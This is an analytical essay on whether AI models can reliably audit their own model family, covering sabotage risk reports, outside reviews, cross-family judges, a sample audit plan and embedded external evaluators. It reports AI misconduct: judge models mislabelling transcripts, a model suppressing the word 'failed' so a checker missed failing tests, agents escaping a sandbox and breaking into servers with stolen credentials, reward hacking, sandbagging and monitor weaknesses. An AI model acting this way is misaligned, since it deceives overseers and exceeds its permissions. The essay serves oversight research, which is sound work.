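A checker can spoil an audit through sabotage only if it has a goal that an honest audit would obstruct, an opportunity to affect the work, and enough skill to do so unnoticed. Any independent checks must also fail to catch the sabotage.

There is little evidence that current models have a lasting aim of this kind. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. The research agents that cheated in Anthropic's experiments were raising their own scores, not protecting another model. Still, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that models in simulated high-stakes settings mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. This shows that a judge model can do so, but not how often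 one would in an ordinary audit.

A misaligned model would have the opportunity to interfere with safety work, since Claude models already do most of Anthropic's coding, auditing and transcript reading. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers also use an unreleased model, Model 2, to generate AI training data.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are skilled enough to sabotage safety work unnoticed. Undermining a long research project without being caught takes sustained competence, and in 2025 Anthropic pointed out that its models lacked it. But a model acting as a judge gives one short answer, and a score of 3 where 7 would have been fair looks like an ordinary mistake. A model's weakness at long tasks is therefore less reassuring about its scoring than about its research. The skill is probably growing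 too, since METR's *Updates* include a warning from October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Independent checks include people reading some transcripts, outsiders running their own tests, and users noticing faults that developers miss. Some automated checks have weaknesses. In 2026, METR stress-tested the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found previously unknown vulnerabilities at both.

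Sabotage requires all four conditions to hold at once, so it is less likely than any one of them. But the conditions tend to become more likely together as models become more capable. Developers give a more capable model more of the work, it can act more subtly, and its work is harder to check.

### Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, contains the clearest published example of a model having an opportunity to interfere with its own evaluation. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that sets up the evaluation tasks, records what the model does and calculates the scores. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could in this way "influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

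Even an honest repair can change a result. If a test keeps crashing on long attempts, the model might fix it by leaving those attempts out of the total. This may raise or lower the score, and a hurried engineer who sees the test running again may not ask why.

Anthropic thought the risk small for this model because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It promised to keep monitoring the problem. One critic, writing four days after the model's release, called this circular, since the tool used to look for the problem might be the one causing it. The critic also complained that Anthropic offered no concrete countermeasures. (The critic had used four AI models to draft and check the critique, one of which was Opus 4.6.)

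The objection is partly right, but Anthropic's case also included evidence that Opus 4.6 could not have influenced. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and how hard researchers have found it to produce subtly misaligned models on purpose. Anthropic argued separately that Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks.

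But that inability also has to be measured, and some of the measurements were poor. Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence in the results of one test of the skills needed for sabotage, because it had clearly failed to draw out the model's full ability. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not produce meaningful results because the model was too aware of being tested. Rerunning some evaluations using code that Opus 4.6 had never edited, and comparing the scores, would answer the critic more directly.

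### How Anthropic argues that sabotage is unlikely

Anthropic makes its case more fully in *risk reports*, which explain why the company believes its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk from the models of summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible.

In the full pilot, Anthropic (2025) made three claims about Claude Opus 4:

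- It was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
- On such tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next, though it might still do something clearly misaligned in rare cases.

For each claim, Anthropic asked whether the model could have faked the evidence. For example, Opus 4 might have been pretending to be unreliable. But Anthropic had trained it hard to perform well, and its errors led staff to use it less and give it less access, which would not help most hidden plans. Earlier models had also improved gradually, so if Opus 4 was faking, models must have jumped from being truly unreliable to being reliable and good at hiding it.

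The evidence that Opus 4 could not keep a secret was less solid. In one test, the model could not avoid mentioning its secret task when it reasoned in writing. But Anthropic was not confident that it had drawn out the model's best performance on such tests. It also disclosed that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which the testers were examining.

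Anthropic then examined nine *pathways*, or routes from a misaligned action to a catastrophe. Two of them concern safety research directly. In *diffuse sandbagging*, a model does slightly worse safety work than it could across many tasks, so that no single act stands out. In *targeted sabotage*, it undermines a particular project. Others include hiding flaws in code to help a future misaligned model, corrupting a successor's training data, and distorting decisions inside a government. For each pathway, Anthropic considered what the model could do, what goals it seemed to have, whether anyone would notice and respond, and any evidence specific to that pathway.

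Anthropic was least able to rule out the pathway in which a model leaks company secrets to harm its developer, which was also the pathway furthest from direct catastrophe. It did not reach a consensus on a precise probability for the overall risk. It said its evidence was strongly reassuring about plans that need long, reliable execution, but less so about one-off actions. It also expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to intentionally subvert many of its assessments.

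Later reports kept much of this structure, but the conclusion has changed.

| Report | Main models | Basis of the argument | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Three claims, nine pathways | Very low, not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Adds a claim that the model could not undermine its assessment | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Six pathways, with the two on safety research still first | Very low, but higher than before |
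| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Eight claims | Low |

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic raised the rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The company thought the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low".

In the August report, Anthropic separates known misalignment from undiscovered misalignment. It also separates *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in certain situations, from *pervasive* misalignment. Undiscovered pervasive misalignment is the most worrying for a self-audit, because a model could have it whether it is working as a researcher, an investigator or a judge.

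Anthropic considers severe misalignment of that kind "very unlikely", based on four arguments that each support a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how Anthropic actually trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". These arguments are not fully independent. The alignment assessment relies heavily on Claude models, as did the assessments of many earlier models, so the first two arguments could fail together. The other two are less vulnerable to this problem.

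Anthropic is less confident about what would happen if such a model existed. It rates catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, including harm from diffuse sandbagging, as "likely to be mitigated". For undiscovered pervasive misalignment, it rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely". So in the case that matters most for self-auditing, Anthropic relies more on its belief that no such model exists than on confidence that it would catch one. It lists as a limitation that models may be better at acting covertly than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

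### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has reviewed three of these assessments. Each time, it broadly agreed with the risk rating but questioned parts of the argument. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other material with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the pilot's methods would be insufficient for models able to subvert evaluations. It also had to assume in many places that Anthropic was answering in good faith.

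METR examined two successive versions of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the overall conclusion and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that some parts needed more analysis. It mainly disagreed about evaluation awareness, which it thought might weaken the alignment assessment.

The August report received a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the company's checks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

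METR's agreement is stronger evidence than Claude's, since METR doesn't share any hidden aim the models might have. But reviewers who see only a developer's report can't check the raw evidence, only the report's reasoning. If a judge model had quietly lowered the misconduct scores behind the report, the reviewers would have relied on those scores too.

### What would justify trusting the work?

Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, distinguishes two ways to decide whether to trust a piece of work. One is to evaluate the output, as a mathematician does when checking a proof line by line. The other is to evaluate the process that produced it. Most people trust calculators this way, without checking every sum, because they know how the machines behave. People usually combine the two methods.

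A scheming model makes both harder. It may choose errors that reviewers are unlikely to spot, and it may behave well while researchers are studying how it works. Good results on easy tasks are then weaker evidence about hard ones, because the model may be able to tell which tasks people can check.

Carlsmith still thinks safe automation is possible. Developers could try to avoid creating scheming models, or to detect the ones they have created. They might also get useful work from a model they do not trust, as long as they can check its output. He would begin with empirical research, which is easier to evaluate than conceptual research. Its results, such as better ways to detect deception or to read a model's internal activity, could then help people decide whether to trust models with conceptual questions.

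That order reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. People can gain trust in an interpretability tool built by a possibly dishonest model by testing it on models in which they planted faults themselves. There is no comparable test for a conceptual argument that a method will keep working on much more capable models. Carlsmith's plan also takes time, and a developer racing its competitors may start relying on models for the conceptual work before it has good grounds to trust them.

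### When each generation vouches for the next

Leike hopes that people need to build only one trustworthy AI alignment researcher, and that this process can then continue over many generations of models. The first model would help align and check a somewhat stronger successor, which would do the same for the next. Because each step is small, no model would have to judge one far beyond its own ability.

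Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a hidden aim, and an honest predecessor catches 80% of such cases. At each step, an honest model then has a 1% chance of passing a misaligned successor. If a misaligned model passes successors that share its aim, no later generation corrects the error, and after ten generations the chance that the current model is misaligned is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

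Even a mediocre outside check reduces this risk considerably. Suppose it catches half of the misaligned models that their predecessors passed, and the developer repairs each one before continuing. If the check has a fresh 50% chance of catching a misaligned aim in every generation, including an aim it missed before, the chance of misalignment after ten generations is only about 1%. If it never catches an aim it has missed once, the chance is about 4.9%. The benefit therefore depends partly on changing the check between generations.

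Parts of this chain already exist. Mythos 5 audited Mythos 5.1, and Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to behave better. Developers also have to decide how old a model to use as the checker. An older model has had less chance to develop the skills needed for sabotage, and people have had longer to notice its faults, but a much stronger successor can fool it more easily. Anthropic found Mythos Preview much better than its predecessors at drawing out bad behaviour, so an older investigator would probably find less of it.

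The risk reports also contain a version of this vouching, even where no model does the checking. In the pilot, Anthropic relied partly on Opus 4's similarity to earlier models it knew better. It extended its conclusions to Opus 4.1 but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose evaluation awareness it described as a warning sign that models might come to subvert its assessments. Arguing from similarity works while models change gradually, but in August 2026 Anthropic listed as a limitation of its case that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

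## Which safeguards make same-family audits more reliable?

An outside check that catches only half of the faults a model family misses would still make a long chain of self-audits much safer. The obvious candidate is a judge model from another developer. It is less likely to favour the audited model's style and shares no obvious goal with it, but it may miss the same faults.

### Judges from another family

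*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second model can correct a first one's biased answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B first answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, each with a cue that might mislead it, such as a claim that most people had chosen option B. An auditor model then received the same question and cue, along with Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer without being told to look for bias.

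The table gives the share of correct final answers, with 200 questions behind each figure.

| Auditor | "Most people chose B" | "Experts recommend B" | Irrelevant remark about B | "I think it's B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
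| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

All five auditors came from outside the Qwen family, and four of them made the answers worse when the cue was majority opinion. Kimi answered 87.5% of those questions correctly on its own, but as an auditor it must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one on at least about 43% of them. The task format may partly explain this result, which is the strangest of the five. Still, a developer clearly can't pick an auditor by how well it resists a bias when working alone.

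Wang and colleagues did better by choosing the auditor separately for each cue. They chose the auditors using half the questions and tested those choices on the other half. This gave 88.4% correct answers, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% with no auditor. The whole gain over GPT-4o came from giving GLM-5 the questions on which the user stated an opinion. The method requires knowing which bias to expect, and an auditor of a new model often doesn't know this. The best auditor also depends on the task. When the models had to pick the better of two responses and the user had stated a preference, GPT-4o and Kimi were both better auditors than GLM-5.

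The study is weaker evidence that an auditor from a different model family does better than one from the same family. In its only same-family pair, Qwen2.5-72B audited answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. That pair averaged 80.7% across the four cues, compared with 82.4% for Qwen2.5-72B paired with GPT-4o, but the two pairs differed in the first judge as well as the auditor. The same-family pair also did better than the GPT-4o pair when the cue was the user's stated opinion.

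Wang and colleagues also measured how similarly the models responded to five test prompts. By this measure, the Qwen and GPT models were about as similar as members of one family, while Kimi was the least similar to the others. So the best auditor for three of the four cues responded much like the model it audited, and the model least like the others was the worst auditor for two of the cues. Five prompts is a small sample, but the result fits the earlier evidence that models from different developers, which share much of their training text, often make the same mistakes.

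In safety audits, a judge from another model family protects better against favouritism and deliberate distortion than against shared blind spots. It helps with blind spots only if it is also good at spotting the fault in question, and the developer has to test this on transcripts like those the model will judge.

### Three developers' judges on one transcript

A developer can also average scores from judges in several model families. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a Petri 2.0 comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the investigators, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored every transcript. Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures.

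Averaging scores across judges limits the effect of one lenient judge. If the Claude judge took 0.6 points off the misconduct score of every Claude model, the average would fall by only 0.2. Google and OpenAI models also each had a judge from their own developer, though a model from a fourth developer would not have had one.

Anthropic reported only the average, so readers can't see whether the GPT and Gemini judges were harsher on Claude than the Claude judge was. Publishing the three scores separately would take almost no effort and would directly test for favouritism. The comparison also used a significantly earlier version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's internal measures suggested was generally weaker on these points, so it did not check the model that the company's partners received.

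### Shared assumptions in the Opus 4.8 audit

One critic of the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 objected that its evaluators were too alike. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised the new model's training transcripts, was one of two investigators in the behavioural audit, and was the only judge in a test of how well the model follows Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Mythos Preview was the other investigator and also reviewed the draft. The critic argued that these evaluators could share wrong assumptions, so their agreement may show only that the model family is consistent.

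The objection is strongest for the constitution test. Opus 4.7 scored about 1,000 conversations per model on 15 qualities, such as honesty, and Opus 4.8 was best or statistically tied for best on all of them. Anthropic warned that a model might score well just because it reasons the way its grader does. It doubted that this had much effect, citing its favouritism test, in which Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. But the grader was Opus 4.7, which had a small, statistically significant bias of up to 0.4 points out of ten. The favouritism test also varied only the author's name, so it could not detect shared assumptions.

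The objection is weaker against the card as a whole, because outside groups also tested the model. Meridian Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a Petri 3.0 comparison with judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Opus 4.8 was the best publicly available model on nearly every measure. The institute also ran its own tests on an early version of Opus 4.8. The model never sabotaged safety research spontaneously, and it continued sabotage already under way 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. The institute urged caution about these results, partly because the model could often detect that it was being tested.

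The Claude evaluators also reported problems. Opus 4.7's summaries helped researchers find that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. Mythos Preview pointed out in its review that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be ideal. So these evaluators don't simply excuse models from their own family, but their criticisms can't reveal what all of them overlooked.

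The outside comparison and the internal audit disagreed on one measure. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than some recent models did, while the Petri results showed the opposite. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic seemed confident the Petri result was wrong. Anthropic may have been right, since the two audits use different scenarios. But an outside check doesn't constrain a developer much if the developer decides which result to believe only after seeing both.

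Later system cards only partly address the critic's objection. Both investigators in the internal audit of Mythos 5.1 were versions of Mythos 5, so they were less varied than the investigators used for Opus 4.8. According to an outside reading of that card, Mythos 5.1 grades Claude models a little too generously, and more so than Mythos 5 did, which would make it a worse judge of its own successor. Anthropic also listed potential blind spots in the audit, including very long sessions and situations with several agents. A judge from another family would not fix these blind spots, because the audit produces no transcripts of such situations to score.

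The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again has a section on testing by the UK institute, according to the outline in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The internal audit now also uses the target's activations, as cheema describes, which may reveal things that every reader of the transcript would miss. But models still interpret and score the activations, so their shared assumptions can still affect the audit.

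### When a rival runs the tests

If only the judge is replaced, the developer still chooses the test scenarios. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company, except OpenAI's o3.

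A rival company brings different scenarios and different people, and it has no commercial reason to excuse what it finds. It may have a reason to exaggerate, so others need to be able to check the transcripts. The 2025 exercise covered models already on sale, so it could not have delayed their release. A company testing a competitor's model from outside also can't search the model's training data or read its activations.

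The Petri comparisons continue part of this work, with a nonprofit and a government institute in place of the rival. They tested models from many developers on the same scenarios, and Opus 4.8's results appeared in its own system card. But they used 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many as Anthropic's internal audit, and those scenarios are public, so later models may recognise them.

### Checks on how the audit runs

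Some safeguards work whichever model does the judging. Hidden test data stops research agents from tuning their work to the test, and makes it less likely that the target has already learned the answers. When Chen and colleagues' agents repaired faulty models, a benchmark the agents had never seen gave better evidence than their leaderboard.

Developers have to recheck their tests with each new model, even if the tests haven't changed, because a test that was sound for older models may not be sound for a new one. While preparing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use training environments either rewarded some form of cheating or left an opening for it. Older models had not been able to find the openings.

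*Writing the method down in advance* stops people or agents from choosing the analysis that gives the answer they want. Suppose a new model is no safer than the old one, and each way of scoring it has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement. Someone who tries ten independent ways has about a 40% chance of finding a false improvement (1 − 0.95^10), and agents can try ten analyses in an afternoon. A fixed plan doesn't correct for a lenient judge, however, because the planned analysis still uses that judge's scores.

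Reviewers also need to reach their verdicts without copying earlier ones. When Anthropic first asked Mythos Preview to review the Opus 4.8 assessment, the model found its own review of the previous system card and wrote something very similar, so Anthropic had to tell it to avoid such material. A second review like that would have looked like further confirmation but added little.

*Separating the researcher from the scorer* means the agent doing the work can't edit or influence the scoring. One session with Opus 4.8 shows why this matters. A checking model read the last 400 kilobytes of the session's record and told Opus 4.8 to keep working whenever it found evidence of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and decided the checker was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push the failures out of the checker's view.

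A judge from another developer would have seen the same misleading record, but a program that read the test results directly would have been much harder to fool this way. *Non-AI measurements* like this work well for definite events, such as an agent deleting a file or sending an email, provided the agent can't alter the logs. They can't determine whether a reply was tactful or flattering. If a model wrote the measuring program, someone also has to check it.

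*Human reading* of the transcripts that a judge flagged removes false alarms. People also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed, to find faults it missed.

### An audit plan for one release

Suppose a developer is about to release Model B, and its best auditor is the previous version, Model A. A reasonable plan might look like this.

1. *Fix the rules.* Before testing begins, staff write down the main measures, the results that would delay the release, and what they will do if the judges disagree. A separate team keeps some scenarios hidden from everyone who is training Model B.
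2. *Choose the judges.* People score several hundred older transcripts, some from models with planted faults. Staff then test Model A and two competitors' models on these transcripts, with names removed, and choose the best outside judge for each kind of fault.
3. *Run the scenarios.* Model A and a competitor's model each investigate the same 2,000 scenarios, which produces 4,000 transcripts. Programs that the agents can't edit record every file change and email.
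4. *Score the transcripts.* Model A and the chosen outside judge score each one in a new conversation. The developer publishes both sets of scores.
5. *Read.* Once the scores are final, a program draws a random sample. People read it along with the flagged transcripts, and form their own view before seeing any score.

Suppose the judges flag 150 of the 4,000 transcripts, and human readers confirm a fault in 90 of them. The readers then check a random 300 of the other 3,850 and find 3 faults. This suggests that the judges missed about 38 faults and caught about 70% of the total. Because the estimate rests on only 3 faults, the judges could plausibly have missed anywhere from 8 to 111, which would put their catch rate anywhere from 92% down to 45%. Agreement between the judges could not provide even this rough estimate.

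The sample also offers some protection against a dishonest judge, because the judge can't know which of its verdicts people will check. If Model A deliberately passed 30 bad transcripts and the outside judge missed them too, the sample would have about a 91% chance of including at least one. With only 10 such transcripts, the chance falls to 56%.

| Safeguard | Favouritism | Shared blind spots | Deliberate distortion | What it leaves open |
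|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names removed, new conversation | Partly | No | No | The judge may favour a familiar style |
| Judge from another family | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | It may be a worse judge, or make the same mistakes |
| Tests designed by a rival or outsider | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Outsiders may not see training data or activations |
| Hidden test data | No | No | Partly | A more capable model may find a leak |
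| Method fixed in advance | No | No | Partly | The planned method may itself be poor |
| Researcher separate from scorer | No | No | Mostly | The scorer may still see a misleading record |
| People read flagged cases | No | No | No | Faults that the judges passed |
| People read a random sample | Partly | Partly | Partly | Rare faults, and faults that people don't recognise |
| Programs read the logs | Yes | For chosen events | Mostly | Anything that needs judgement |

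Shared blind spots are the hardest failure to guard against, because a program can catch only events that someone thought to record, and people can catch only what they recognise. None of these safeguards helps much if Model B behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested, or if the fault appears only in a situation that no scenario covers.

The developer could test the whole plan by running it on a copy of Model B with a planted fault. The audit may miss the fault. According to one outside account, Anthropic trained a version of Opus that engaged in reward hacking, and that version passed the company's automated alignment assessment with a slightly better overall score than before.

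## How are safety teams staffed, and who assesses their work?

The audit plan for Model B requires people to read 450 transcripts. At 20 minutes each, that takes 150 hours, or less than a week for five people. The rest of the work is harder to staff. Someone has to write the rules, choose the judges and tell the company's leaders when a result should delay the release. That person needs enough standing for the leaders to listen.

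### How many people work on safety?

Outsiders can't easily tell how AI companies staff their safety teams. There seem to be no comparable, up-to-date public figures for the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or for the share of computing power those staff use. Headcounts would also be hard to interpret, because companies can define safety work differently. One might include the engineers who train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, while another might count only researchers who study hidden aims in AI systems.

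Headcount is an even weaker measure of how much work a safety team does now that agents do many of the tasks that once filled a researcher's day. At the rates in the study by Chen and colleagues, an hour of a researcher's pay would buy more than 37 hours of agent work. A small team with plenty of computing power can now run more experiments than a large team without it.

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known pledge of computing power for safety. It set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety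 had become a lower priority than products.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023, so even if it had kept the pledge in full, that amount would have been a smaller share of its total each year as the company grew. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of the starting amount is 2.5% of the total after three years.

OpenAI closed another safety group, its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, which has an independent Safety and Security Committee, now provides part of the company's oversight. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that outside evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to bodies like these. They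 also want each developer to make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes an index in which a panel of experts grades developers on safety. The July 2025 edition graded seven companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for existential risks. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

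Some of the panel's evidence comes from the companies themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about outside testing before release by listing the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said that outside assessors had received early versions and final candidates of its o3 model.

That is useful but coarse, because two developers could both answer yes even if one gave its testers three weeks and access to the model's private reasoning, and the other gave them three days and a chat window. Grades from July 2025 also predate the security incidents of 2026 and were given before evaluators began working inside developers.

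When a developer is open about problems in a system card, reviewers have more to criticize. The card for Mythos Preview, for example, would have looked better if Anthropic had not admitted that an outside comparison used an earlier version of the model. A fair reviewer therefore has to grade openness separately from what it reveals, and a high grade for openness is weak evidence that a model is safe.

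Developers also leave themselves room to decide how much outside testing to allow. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate" in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model over the internet, shortly before its release. In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, a swarm of the company's agents escaped from their isolated environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, looking for information they needed for a task. As Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose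 much earlier in development. How much damage an internal model can do also depends on the company's monitors and permissions, which an outside tester can't see.

METR had tried a different approach at Anthropic in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. One of the vulnerabilities METR found was that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's system to mislabel an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A better judge model would not have solved this problem, because the flaw could keep transcripts from reaching the model at all.

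After the Hugging Face break-in, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Being there let them ask how OpenAI had put together the data and request a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to one critic, those agents ran on a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. If so, the investigation relied partly on a model to assess its own behaviour, even though the investigators were independent.

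Working on site can also be safer than testing remotely, because evaluators can use the developer's machines and don't need to send access keys over the internet. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Charnock and colleagues call this kind of work *embedded assessment* and compare it to inspections in banks, nuclear plants and food factories. They recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, stay continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Both early assessments fell well short of this. They were brief, involved few people and covered a narrow range of activity.

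### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR or the investigation. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over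 AI risks*, 2026).

The three published a joint letter on 8 October, and each gave a different account of what had happened.

- Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not finished doing so.
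- Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to *The Information* about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The publication had run an article on the subject in September.

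Public information doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees, and the rules for sharing information with an outside investigator may have been stricter than Korbak thought. But the dispute could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Evaluators depend on employees to answer questions frankly. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which answers are safe to give, so the cautious choice is to say less.

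The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. But OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. Whether it gives outside auditors enough access is still in dispute.

### What the evaluators can see and say

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

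OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations, each to assess a defined subject. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitors. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal activity of models during training.

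| Evaluator | Access | Duration | Payment | What the developer can redact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Ongoing, as pledged | No cash, but METR accepts free use of models | Sensitive information in agreed categories | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Four months | Unclear | Confidential information, including evidence | Two reports |
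| METR at OpenAI | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | No cash, as above | Confidential information | After redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Six weeks | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
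| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity | Unclear | Unclear | Confidential information | Findings as the work progresses |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest, but Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the categories it can redact. Anthropic redacted heavily in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what the missing evidence shows.

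OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can study at least one internal-only model and read models' raw reasoning, but they can publish results only about released models. This is a serious limit because evaluators wanted to work inside developers largely to examine risks from models the public never sees. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, so someone outside OpenAI's management will know what Transluce found, even if the public doesn't.

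Apollo Research can't publish something an OpenAI engineer mentions informally, such as that a monitor was switched off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

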